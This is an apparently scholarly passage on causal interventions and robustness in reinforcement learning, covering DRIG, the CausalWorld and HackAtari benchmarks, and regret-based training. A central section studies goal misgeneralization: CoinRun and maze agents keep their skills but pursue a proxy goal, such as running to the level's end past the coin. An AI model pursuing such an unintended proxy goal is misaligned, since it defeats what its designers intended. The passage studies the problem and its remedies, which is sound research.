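If the anchor is the environment label, it predicts the mean error in each environment. Anchor regression therefore penalises differences between environments in the error's mean but not in its variance. Shen and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective when the environments differ only by constant shifts in the noise.

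In the two-covariate example, the added training noise has mean zero, so anchor regression gives coefficients of 1.1 and 1.5 for every γ, the same as least squares on the pooled data. Its error in the strong test on X₁ is therefore 1.66, whereas DRIG reaches 0.77. If the training environment had instead shifted X₁ by a constant of about 2.8, the mean squared shift would also have been 8, and both methods would have reached 0.77.

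Changes in variance also reduce the number of environments needed. One constant shift covers one direction, so recovering the causal predictor from mean shifts requires more environments than there are covariates. But a single extra environment that adds independent noise to every covariate covers all their directions. Peters and colleagues likewise needed only two environments when one environment changed every noise term except the target's.

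The theorem requires a reference environment whose noise is no stronger in any direction than the noise in any other environment. Shen and colleagues also prove a version with weaker conditions. They generated 10,000 random sets of three environments without such a reference, and 3,480 of the sets met the weaker conditions.

### Single-cell and intensive-care data

Shen and colleagues tested the method on measurements of gene activity in single human cells, which Replogle and colleagues published in 2022. They used the ten most active genes, one as the target and the other nine as covariates. The training data contained 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten further environments of 100 to 500 cells. In each of these ten environments, a CRISPR intervention had altered the activity of one of the ten genes.

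The researchers tested on 50 of the hundreds of other environments, each with an intervention on a gene outside the ten. They chose the 50 in which least squares fitted to the undisturbed cells did worst. DRIG's worst-case error across these environments fell as γ increased, but changed little once γ exceeded about 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern but generally had a higher worst-case error, which suggests that differences in variance were useful here. This experiment measured only prediction error and did not check predicted causes as the yeast study had.

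The choice of test environments favours large values of γ, because it guarantees that γ = 0 does badly. Results for individual environments were more mixed. As γ increased, the error fell steadily in some environments and fell then rose in others. In some it rose throughout, probably because the intervention had little effect on the ten genes. It is also unclear whether the undisturbed cells qualify as a reference in the theorem's sense, since the target was the only gene whose variance was consistently higher in the intervention environments.

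Users without data from the test environment have to choose γ from their knowledge of the subject. Shen and colleagues also propose a version called DRIG-A, which adjusts to a small sample from the test environment. With relatively few labelled cells from the 50 test environments, it did better than all the methods that used only training data. Its advantage over least squares on the labelled test cells shrank as the number of those cells grew.

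The second application uses intensive-care records from four regions of the United States as training environments. The task is to predict a patient's heart rate 48 hours after admission from 17 measurements, such as blood values, age and weight, and 14 indicators of missing data. None of the four regions is an obvious reference, so the general form of DRIG compares each region with whichever has the lowest error. This application illustrates the need for DRIG-A, because a new hospital has its patients' measurements immediately but must wait two days for their heart rates. But the regions differ in ways that nobody controlled, so this application cannot test how well the method handles an intervention of known strength and direction.

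### What carries over to sequential decisions

Shen and colleagues prove their theorem for prediction, not for choosing actions, but the algebra still applies to some parts of a sequential problem. If the transitions, the rewards and a fixed policy are all linear, the return over a fixed number of steps is a linear function of the current state plus future noise. Treating the return as Y and the current state as X turns any change in future noise into a change in the noise of Y. The theorem thus covers predicting this return, with limits that depend on the noise in training.

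These limits apply to the noise accumulated over all the steps. In the linear system of Zhang and colleagues, noise accumulates in x1, so extra noise with a variance of 1 per step adds 100 to its variance after 100 steps. Shifts can therefore be much larger in long episodes than in the short ones a predictor was trained on, even if the noise at each step is the same.

An agent that is still learning violates a more basic assumption of the theorem, that B stays the same. For example, a new policy might push a cart harder whenever its pole tilts, which would change the coefficient in B that links the tilt to the cart's next velocity. Data from different stages of training would then differ because of the policy as well as the interventions.

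A low worst-case prediction error also does not guarantee a high worst-case return. Overestimating the return of every action by the same amount does not change which action looks best, but a much smaller error can reverse the choice between two nearly equal actions. The theorem limits only the average size of the errors, not their effect on decisions.

For nonlinear predictors, Shen and colleagues offer simulations but no proof. They passed a single covariate through either a cube root or a softplus function, a smooth curve that is nearly flat on one side and nearly straight on the other. A nonlinear version of DRIG had the lowest errors of the methods they compared. The linear version did reasonably well with the softplus function but much worse with the cube root. An agent that learns from images relies on far more complicated functions than these.

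## CausalWorld, a robot benchmark built from interventions

In a physics simulator, researchers can control the direction and strength of every change between training and test, which nobody could do with the intensive-care records. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark that uses this control to measure which changes a robot's learned block-moving skills still work after. In older benchmarks, such as collections of Atari games, it was mostly unclear how much any two tasks had in common.

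The simulated robot is a copy of TriFinger, an open-source design that costs about 5,000 dollars to build. It has three fingers with three joints each, and its task is to fill a goal shape with blocks. The reward, which is also the score in every test, is the fraction of the goal shape's volume that the blocks occupy. The tasks range from pushing one block across the floor to building towers, and the robot has ten seconds per block.

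### Two ranges for every variable

Users can set gravity, friction, the position of the goal, and the size, mass, colour and position of the blocks, among other things. Each variable has two ranges that do not overlap. Range A is for training and for tests under familiar conditions, while range B is for out-of-distribution tests. Some examples, with lengths in metres and masses in kilograms:

| Variable | Range A | Range B |
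|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Length of each side of a block | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Block's distance from the centre | 0 to 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Strength of gravity | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| Each colour channel (red, green, blue) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

A tester can draw all the variables from B, or draw one from B and keep the others in A. For pushing, Ahmed and colleagues define twelve evaluation protocols. P0 is the default task. Each of the others draws new values for certain variables at the start of every episode and leaves the rest at their defaults. ("Pose" means position and orientation.)

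| Variables that change | Drawn from A | Drawn from B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | P1 | P2 |
| Block size | P3 | – |
| Block's starting pose | P4 | – |
| Goal pose | P5 | – |
| Starting pose and goal pose | – | P6 |
| Both poses and block mass | P7 | P8 |
| Both poses, block mass and floor friction | – | P9 |
| All variables | P10 | P11 |

An agent's score is its success at the end of each episode, averaged over 200 episodes. Mass is the only variable with its own protocol in both ranges, so it is the only one for which a single comparison isolates the effect of moving from A to B. Colour changes only in P10 and P11, where all the other variables change too.

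A test that draws more variables from B is not always further from the training conditions. The force needed to keep a block sliding is roughly friction × mass × gravity. If all three come from A, this force is between 0.03 and 0.27 newtons. In P11 all three come from B, and the force is between 0.11 and 0.56 newtons, because weaker gravity partly offsets the greater mass and friction. P9 leaves gravity at its default. If the default is Earth's 9.8 m/s², the force is between 0.26 and 0.78 newtons, almost entirely outside the range from A.

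### Why the same intervention has two descriptions

The command do(floor_color='white', block_size=0.065) sets two variables to constants, so within one episode it is a hard intervention. Over many episodes, a program that draws a new mass each time gives the mass a distribution. A test that draws from B instead of A changes this distribution, which is a soft intervention. The two descriptions are compatible because a block's mass has no causes in the model, and for such a variable hard and soft interventions do not differ.

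The same command can also amount to a soft intervention on another variable. In simplified form, a block's velocity v changes in each time step according to

v′ = v + (F/m)·Δt

where F is the net force on the block, m its mass and Δt the length of the step. The standard numerical observation in CausalWorld does not include the mass. In a model that leaves it out, doubling m from 0.03 to 0.06 halves the coefficient that links force to velocity, and the velocity still depends on the force.

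By contrast, moving a block in the middle of an episode cuts a dependence. The block's position normally depends on its previous position and on what the fingers do, and the intervention overrides both. CausalWorld permits such interventions, but all twelve protocols intervene only at the first time step.

Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2021), in the conference version of *CausalWorld*, explain that an agent should ignore a new block colour but adapt to a new mass or a new goal, which may change the reward itself. Most of the protocols change causal ancestors of the reward, such as mass and friction, so they test adaptation, whereas the tests in Colored MNIST and in the linear system of Zhang and colleagues changed only variables that a good predictor could ignore. An agent that fails with heavy blocks may not know how to push them, so its failure is not evidence that it relied on a false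 cue.

### What each training regime achieved

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents under three regimes, which they call curricula:

- **Curriculum 0:** the default task in every episode, with no interventions.
- **Curriculum 1:** a new goal pose from range A in every episode.
- **Curriculum 2:** new values from range A for all variables in every episode.

They used three standard algorithms: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Soft Actor-Critic and TD3. The four tasks were pushing a block, picking it up, moving it over an obstacle and stacking two blocks. Five runs of each combination produced 180 agents. PPO trained for up to 100 million time steps and the other two for 10 million. The agents received positions, velocities and sizes as numbers instead of images. They also received extra reward for moving their fingers towards the block and the block towards the goal, because no agent succeeded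 without it.

Given enough training, the algorithms solved the three tasks with a single block, but none learned to stack two blocks. Their scores on the stacking task stayed below 0.5, which suggests that they learned only to push the lower block into place. Under curriculum 2, agents rarely made significant progress on any task, even after 100 million steps.

The paper shows the pushing scores for the twelve protocols as bars in a chart, without listing the values. Its written findings are:

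| Training | Default task (P0) | New starting poses (P4) | New goal poses (P5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum 0 | good | good | weak |
| Curriculum 1 | good | good | good |
| Curriculum 2 | no useful skill | no useful skill | no useful skill |

Varying the goal in training therefore led to success with new goals, while success with new starting poses required no such variation. Ahmed and colleagues explain that an agent creates variation in the block's position itself, by pushing the block to many places as it learns. It cannot move the goal, so the experimenter has to vary it. The warehouse robot had the same problem, since it could move parcels but could not change the display directly.

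Under curriculum 0, the goal's coordinates are also the same in every episode, so an agent can earn full reward without using them. CausalWorld's *Evaluation Protocols*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, compares an agent trained with a single goal to one trained with random goals. The first overfits to its goal, while the second can push the block towards other goals as well. Although the goals in P5 come from range A, P5 is an out-of-distribution test for the first agent, because range A is familiar only for the variables that changed during training.

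Randomising every variable stopped the agents from learning anything useful. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the agents may have needed more data, or that there may be no single strategy that works for all the values, given that the agents could not observe some of the variables, such as mass and friction. In the second case, the algorithm would not be at fault. Adding these variables to the observation, which CausalWorld allows, would help to distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also doesn't show which variables made learning so hard, because curriculum 2 changes them all together, though colour can be ruled out because these agents did not observe it.

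Wang and Jin (2024), in *Exploring CausalWorld*, looked for ways to speed up learning on the pushing task when the block's size, its weight or the goal's position varies at random. They attribute the slow start to a shortage of successful examples, because an untrained agent seldom gets the block to the goal, where most of the reward is. They tried starting from an agent already trained on a simpler task and introducing the difficulties in stages. The number of stages, their content and the timing of the transitions were critical. They also tried to train agents from camera images, using several types of image-processing network, but none of these agents learned the task.

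### New colours, a new shape and a real robot

Agents can learn from images if the task is simpler and a separate network learns to process the images first. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) adapted CausalWorld so that only one finger moves. The finger has to reach a cube in one task and push the cube to a goal in the other.

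The researchers trained 240 encoders, networks that compress an image into ten numbers, on simulated images with cubes of eight colours. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on their output, using cubes of only four of those colours. The policies also received the joint angles and velocities and, for pushing, the position of the goal.

Training the encoder and the policy in two stages let the researchers test on colours that were new only to the policy and on colours that were new to both. For the reaching task, they also replaced the cube with a sphere, in familiar and unfamiliar colours. The last test environment was the real robot. Setting the object's colour is a hard intervention on an irrelevant variable, and the CausalWorld protocols never change colour alone.

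All the policies for the reaching task scored almost perfectly in training. With a sphere in the training colours, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average, and the mean success score was 95%. When the sphere's colours were new to both the encoder and the policy, almost 70% of policies still came within 5 cm, with an average success score above 80%. However, the object in the reaching task cannot move, so a sphere differs from a cube mainly in how it looks. The test is therefore little evidence of how the policies would cope with an object that rolls.

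Träuble and colleagues then looked for properties of the encoders and policies that predicted success in the tests:

- **Reward in training** predicted success with colours that the encoder had seen, but not with colours that were new to it. The same was true of how accurately the encoder could reconstruct its training images.
- **A simple prediction task** worked in both cases. The researchers trained a small network to read facts such as the cube's position from the encoder's output, then measured its error on images with a similar change of colour. Training a policy to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computation as this.
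- **Disentanglement**, the degree to which each of the ten numbers represents one property of the scene, did not help. It had a weak correlation with success, which disappeared when the researchers compared encoders whose outputs were equally informative about the scene.

Adding noise to the images while training the encoder also improved success under the larger shifts.

The prediction task requires some labelled images from the new conditions, so choosing a policy with it uses information about the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had asked researchers to disclose this kind of selection. But the error on simulated images with new colours also predicted success on the real robot, which is better evidence that the method can work for conditions not used in the choice.

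The researchers ran 960 reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube, and many had high success scores without further training. They selected 50 policies whose encoders had done well in the prediction task on real images, and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube, though the figure would probably be lower for policies chosen at random. For pushing, the researchers also selected promising policies and recorded several successful episodes.

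### Later uses and newer benchmarks

Other researchers have since used CausalWorld, though not always for its original purpose. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) evaluates its method with the twelve protocols and the two ranges. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) instead uses a reaching task with several objects, in which an episode ends without reward if the finger touches the wrong object first. The objects' positions are random, so an agent cannot identify the target by its position.

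Range B always lies at one end of range A, so the standard tests with B require extrapolation. Interpolation could be tested by training on light and heavy blocks and testing on medium ones. *WhatIf* (2026), which uses CausalWorld, separates interpolation from extrapolation results in its experimental design. It also copies the simulator at a chosen moment and runs different actions from the same state with the same random seed, so any difference in outcome is due to the action.

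*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) discusses CausalWorld alongside CompoSuite, a benchmark that tests agents on new combinations of robot, object, objective and obstacle. An agent may have seen each part of a combination before, but it has never seen the values in CausalWorld's range B. In both benchmarks, these tests measure what a trained policy can do without further learning, not how quickly it could adapt with practice.

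Newer platforms offer similar control over a wider range of tasks. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contributes 11 environments for testing causal methods. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced a platform for world models, which predict the consequences of actions and can help an agent plan. Users can change visual and physical properties in each of its environments. These include colours, lighting, masses and friction, according to the later paper *stable-worldmodel* (2026). In Atari games, the platform can change only the image because the games' inner workings are inaccessible. This can test whether an agent ignores irrelevant variables, but not how it copes with new physics.

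Some recent benchmarks change several variables at once. RoboTwin 2.0, which *Zeva-Ego* (2026) uses to evaluate a robot control system, contains 50 tasks for two-armed robots. It has a clean setting and a randomised one that adds clutter and changes the lighting, background textures, table height and wording of the instructions. If a robot does worse in the randomised setting, we cannot tell from the two scores alone which of these changes was responsible.

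## CoinRun and training that never separates the goal from its location

In CausalWorld, agents trained with one fixed goal scored poorly when the goal moved. The score alone could not show whether they lacked the skill to reach the new goal or were not heading for it. This is easier to tell in CoinRun, a simple platform game, because a skilled agent that runs straight past its target is easy to recognise.

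Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents perform on new levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program can generate as many different levels as researchers want, but the coin is at the end of every one.

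Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. Normally the coin's position depends on where the level ends. Random placement removes this dependence, so the test is a hard intervention on the coin's position. The controls, the kinds of obstacle and the reward for touching the coin stayed the same.

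The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

### How often the agents missed the coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. Coins often lie in the agent's path, however, and a program that always moved right and jumped at random got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's lead of 3.6 percentage points may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one recording, the agent jumps against the right-hand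 wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so seeing the coin may have slightly influenced their route.

"Reach the end" is ambiguous, since an agent could be moving right or heading for the wall behind the coin. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggested that the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right. The part that estimates future reward had instead learned to rely on the wall's location. One network can therefore contain two different substitutes for the same goal.

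Looking inside a network on ordinary levels might not have revealed the problem. An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent had suggested that it valued the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) applied the same tools to levels with the coin moved and found that the coin generally no longer received any positive value. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the network had been trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed.

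### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with randomly placed coins. When 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often, and larger shares helped further. A reader of the 2021 post, adamShimi, judged from its graph that 2% had cut the failure rate to about a third, but also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share grew. adamShimi suggested that this may be because a few altered levels are enough to discourage running right but not enough to teach the harder skill of reaching a coin anywhere.

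*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports another remedy. Training with the coin placed at random within the rightmost 20% of every level produced an agent that could find coins anywhere in the level. This is a soft intervention, because the coin's position still depends on where the level ends. It moves the coin a shorter distance than the test does, but it separates the coin from the end in nearly every level instead of one in fifty.

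Small displacements do not always work so well. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

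### Whether the agent failed

In the original training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so more practice on them could not favour one goal over the other. Similarly, more data from the first warehouse could not determine how much weight to give the display.

This makes it odd to blame the agent. If the researchers had wanted a program that finishes levels, and had used the coin only to mark the finish, the same test behaviour would have counted as a success, and an agent that went for a coin halfway through the level would have misgeneralized.

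In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and was then tested on a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Nothing in training indicated whether the agent should follow the colour or the shape, so choosing the gem is wrong only if the designer wanted it to find lines.

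There are still good reasons to use the CoinRun test. The coin was visible and accessible, and touching it still earned the reward. The training method could also teach the task, since altering a small share of the levels improved the results so much. Anyone who wants to use the agent needs to know where it will go, whether or not its training gave it a reason to go there.

The test is therefore a fair measure of the trained policy, because it reveals which of two rules the policy follows, and the training score cannot. But it is unfair to judge the learning algorithm by this test, since no algorithm could have inferred the designers' intended goal from those levels alone.

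An algorithm could, however, detect that there are two candidate goals. Armstrong and colleagues' system explored 50 test levels without rewards and derived two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. An agent trained to pursue both got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. After a person picked the right reward function, the figure rose to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check, but in this experiment a single choice between two pictures was enough to identify the goal.

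### Why rare separating levels may not be enough

Adding levels that separate the two goals removes the ambiguity in principle. Ordinary training may still fail to use them, because it maximises the average return over all training levels, and rare levels hardly affect an average. Suppose that one level in 1,000 separates the coin from the end, that reaching the coin is worth 1, and that an agent heading for the end always misses the coin in these levels:

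| Policy | Average return in training | Return when every level separates the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1.000 | 1 |
| Go to the end | 0.999 | 0 |

Training rarely finds the very best policy. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average, either policy could be the result.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Let α be the share of separating levels in training, and let ε be how far a solution's average training return may fall below the best possible, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no greater than ε, some policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still counts as a solution. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not establish that it is likely, because it does not model which solutions a neural network tends to learn.

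Their alternative is to train against the worst case, measured by regret:

regret of a policy in a level = best possible return in that level − the policy's return

An imagined adversary chooses the mixture of levels with the highest expected regret, and training searches for a policy that minimizes this maximum. In the example, the policy that goes to the end has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in separating ones. The adversary would pick only separating levels, raising the policy's expected regret from 0.001 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret is also within ε of the best return on every mixture of the available levels. The basic version assumes that the policy can observe the whole level.

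Using regret avoids a problem with training on the levels with the lowest returns, which is that some levels may be impossible, for example because the cheese is walled off. Every policy gets a return of 0 in such levels, so an adversary that minimizes returns could choose only these, and the agent would learn nothing. Regret is also 0 in impossible levels, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them.

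### Results of training with regret

Practical methods only approximate this adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two of them, prioritized level replay and ACCEL, with domain randomization, which trains on levels as the generator produces them. Prioritized level replay estimates the agent's regret in randomly generated levels, stores those with the highest estimates and trains on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce similar ones. Neither method requires knowing in advance what the false goal is or which levels would expose it.

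The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of training levels that separated the true goal from the false one, from 0.001% to 10%. In the first world, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze during training. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent needed keys to open chests, and training levels usually had more chests than keys, so an agent could do well by collecting every key. Almost all the test levels separated the two goals.

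Domain randomization needed about 10% separating levels in the first and third worlds but only about 1% in the second. With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL given the exact best possible return for each level, was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000.

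Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that 2% prevented goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues themselves claimed only a great improvement. Either way, the variation across their three worlds is a reason not to treat 2% as a rule of thumb.

Outside such simple worlds, the best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so in practice regret is estimated using the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. If the agent has always run past the cheese, its highest return and its current return are both 0. The estimated regret is then also 0, and a level that would expose the false goal looks useless for training. In the world with keys and chests, where the agent rarely gets a good return by chance in levels that separate the true goal from the false one, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

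The adversary cannot help by giving some levels more weight than others if no training level separates the goals, as in the original CoinRun experiment. ACCEL could overcome this when its edits could create levels that separate them, for example by moving the cheese. This works only if someone has allowed for the right kind of edit and if the reward is correct in unusual levels, where designers may have thought about it least.

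### Correlations the agent creates itself

An agent intervenes whenever it acts, but the CoinRun agent cannot move the coin, just as the warehouse robot could not change its display. Even an agent that can separate two variables by acting may stop doing so once it has learned a good policy.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this in a small maze with two goals, one green and one purple. A green or purple signal, which the agent sees only at the start, identifies the correct goal. The reward is +1 for reaching that goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always observes its location and can remember earlier observations.

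An agent that moves at random needs both the signal and its location to predict the reward. Once an agent has learned the task, it takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. Its location then shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time. The correlation between location and correct goal exists only because the agent follows this policy. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding.

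In the test, ice in the middle of the maze makes an agent on the upper route slip to the lower one, and an agent on the lower route slip to the upper one. The correct goal does not change, so an agent that remembers the signal could still find it. Agents trained without ice performed much worse with it, because they could no longer choose the correct goal once off their usual route.

The ice is a soft intervention that reverses a correlation, like the test in Colored MNIST. The agent's location after the slip still depends on the signal, but the upper route now indicates purple. A hard intervention that put the agent on a random route would make its location uninformative, and a policy based on location alone would be right half the time instead of never.

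The learning process is easier to blame for this failure than for the one in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues built the correlation into the training levels, whereas here the original maze allowed every route the ice forces on the agent. Suau and colleagues therefore call the problem "out-of-trajectory" generalization, because the agent must cope with unfamiliar paths through a familiar environment. The agent could have taken these paths while it was still exploring early in training. But PPO, the algorithm they used, learns from recent experience, and as the policy settles, that experience contains fewer and fewer of the paths from which the agent could learn why the signal matters.

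So acting does not guarantee the benefits of an experiment. For that, some of the agent's choices have to break its usual pattern.

### Rewarding the agent for experiments

One way to break the pattern is to pay the agent for doing so. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, alternate between learning a causal model and looking for errors in it:

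1. Collect data with the current policy.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts each variable from the values of all variables one step earlier, and treat each large weight as an arrow in a causal graph.
3. Choose an arrow to test, and reward the agent for producing a situation that contradicts it.
4. Train the agent on this reward, add the new data and fit the model again.

If the model contains a positive arrow from one variable to another, the agent earns reward for simultaneously making the first as high and the second as low as possible. In the maze with two goals, a similar reward could lead the agent to take the upper route after a purple signal. This would show that taking the upper route does not make green the right goal.

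Random behaviour would eventually try everything, and Volodin and colleagues prove that it is enough if some causal model of the kind being fitted can predict the data perfectly. With noise it may not be. In a simplified version of their example, an agent receives a reward after visiting either of two places, B and C. One indicator lights up at both places but fails 5% of the time. A second never fails, but it lights up only at C. To reach B, the agent must make the same choice eleven times in a row, while C is one step away. The two indicators then predict the reward with the following error rates:

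| Who collects the data | Share of episodes that end at B | Error with the first indicator | Error with the second indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that acts at random | about 0.1% | 5% | about 0.1% |
| An agent that always heads for B | 100% | 5% | 100% |

Data from random behaviour favour the second indicator, although it fails completely at B. Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct causal graph as the one with the lowest error under the worst possible policy. Here, that graph relies on the first indicator. The problem resembles training in which levels that separate the goal from its location are rare, except that the agent can go to B whenever it has a reason to.

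The researchers tested the method in a grid world with food, keys, chests and a button that switches a lamp on and off without affecting the reward. It produced better causal models than data from a random policy or from a policy trained on the ordinary reward. They measured success by the accuracy of the causal graph, so the result does not show that an agent would earn more reward. They also defined the variables by hand, whereas the CoinRun agent had to learn from pixels. No reward of this kind would have helped in the original CoinRun levels, because the coin is always at the end and an agent cannot get there without reaching the coin.

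### When nobody can produce the missing environment

Some variables are beyond the control of both the agent and its designers. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic go together because of the sun and the daily pattern of human activity, which the car does not observe, and neither causes the other. A special event can fill the roads at night, and a policy that has learned to associate darkness with light traffic may then fail. The designers cannot reschedule a city's activities to collect training data, and they may not know what the next change will be.

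A standard response is robust reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy with the best worst-case return when the transition probabilities may differ from those in training by up to a fixed amount. This method treats all deviations of the same size alike. Ding and colleagues argue that a small limit leaves out heavy traffic at night, while a large one includes so many unrealistic situations that the policy becomes too cautious.

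They instead keep the causal mechanisms fixed and vary the distribution of the hidden common cause. Suppose activity follows its usual pattern on 90% of training days. If the limit on the change in probability is 0.6, the usual pattern may hold on only 30% of days in the worst case. Traffic and brightness then occur in new combinations, but each still responds to activity and the sun as before.

Ding and colleagues prove that when the limit exceeds one half, there are tasks in which their optimal policy earns at least T/8 more than the standard robust policy in the worst case, where T is the number of steps and each step earns at most 1. In an 80-step task, that is at least 10 points out of a possible 80. The advantage holds whatever limit the standard method uses. However, the theorem only establishes that such tasks exist, and it compares the policies under the kind of change that the new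 method prepares for.

In experiments on eight driving and manipulation tasks, a practical version of the method outperformed every alternative tested. The formal model assumes that the hidden cause affects the reward only through the state. Training on imagined changes also depends on how well the model captures the hidden cause's effects, which is hard to check without data from a busy night.

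## Altered Atari games and the conditions of a fair test

Atari games are a standard benchmark in reinforcement learning. The console's memory stores each object in a game as a few numbers, so a program can easily create a new environment by changing those numbers during play. HackAtari is a collection of such programs. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced the collection with 50 variations on 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) expanded it to more than 224 variations on over 33 games and used it to compare trained agents with people.

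Most of the variations make the game easier. An agent may do worse in a harder game even if it has learned the right skill. But a person who has mastered the original game should do at least as well in an easier one, so a large drop in an agent's score there suggests that it had relied on something the game doesn't require.

### Changing a game through its memory

Whether a change is a hard or a soft intervention depends on whether the program overwrites a value in memory or adds to the one that the game has just calculated. HackAtari contains both kinds:

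| Game | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball | hard, for part of each rally |
| Pong | The ball drifts to one side as it flies | soft |
| Freeway | All the cars stop | hard |
| Freeway | All the cars have the same colour, whatever their lane | hard |
| Seaquest | The submarine's oxygen stays full | hard |

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent could position its own paddle by watching the ball or the opponent's paddle, just as the warehouse robot could read the tray or the display. If the opponent's paddle stops after each return, an agent that watches the ball should win more easily because its opponent is weaker, but an agent that watches the opponent's paddle will move to the wrong place.

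Unlike the display, the opponent's paddle is a causal ancestor of the reward, because its position determines whether the ball comes back. It is a false cue only for locating the ball. Intervening on a relevant variable can therefore also reveal a false cue.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports that deep agents' scores drop sharply on simplified games, across several learning algorithms and network designs, while human players show no such drops. The 2024 paper gives a more optimistic account of neurosymbolic agents, which combine neural networks with explicit rules about objects. It argues that these agents learn separate skills that are easy to recombine or adjust when a game changes. However, they may still fail on the changed game until someone makes those adjustments.

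The 2025 paper concludes that researchers should judge agents on variations held out of training, and not only on the game they practised. An obvious objection, which also arose over the coin in CoinRun, is that an agent trained on one version had no evidence about the others. Comparing agents with humans doesn't answer this objection, because people bring evidence from outside the game. Someone who plays Freeway for the first time already knows that a parked car will not hit anyone.

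The objection is stronger for some variations than for others. If the opponent's paddle in Pong sometimes lags behind a steep shot, its position doesn't always match the ball's in ordinary play, and an agent could learn which of the two matters. Ordinary Freeway has no stationary cars, so a low score on a variation that has them would be weak evidence of how well the algorithm learns from its data.

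### One policy for every version

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that at least one policy should be optimal in every training and test task of a benchmark. Supervised learning usually meets this condition automatically. A brightened photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so one classifier can label both versions correctly. New wall textures in CoinRun also meet the condition, because they don't change the best move.

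Changes to the laws of motion can violate the principle. Irpan and Song consider simulated robots whose observations contain the position and velocity of each joint. If gravity differs between tasks and the observation doesn't include it, the best action for the same observation can differ too. A memoryless policy, which chooses its action from the current observation alone, then cannot be optimal in every task.

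A small example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a drone moves up or down according to

v′ = v + a − g

where v is its velocity, a the upward acceleration from its motors and g gravity, with time steps of one second. At each step it loses (a − g)² points. Gravity is either 5 or 10 for a whole episode, and the starting velocity varies so much that a single reading says almost nothing about gravity. The right action is a = 5 in one case and a = 10 in the other. A compromise of 7.5 loses 6.25 points per step in both.

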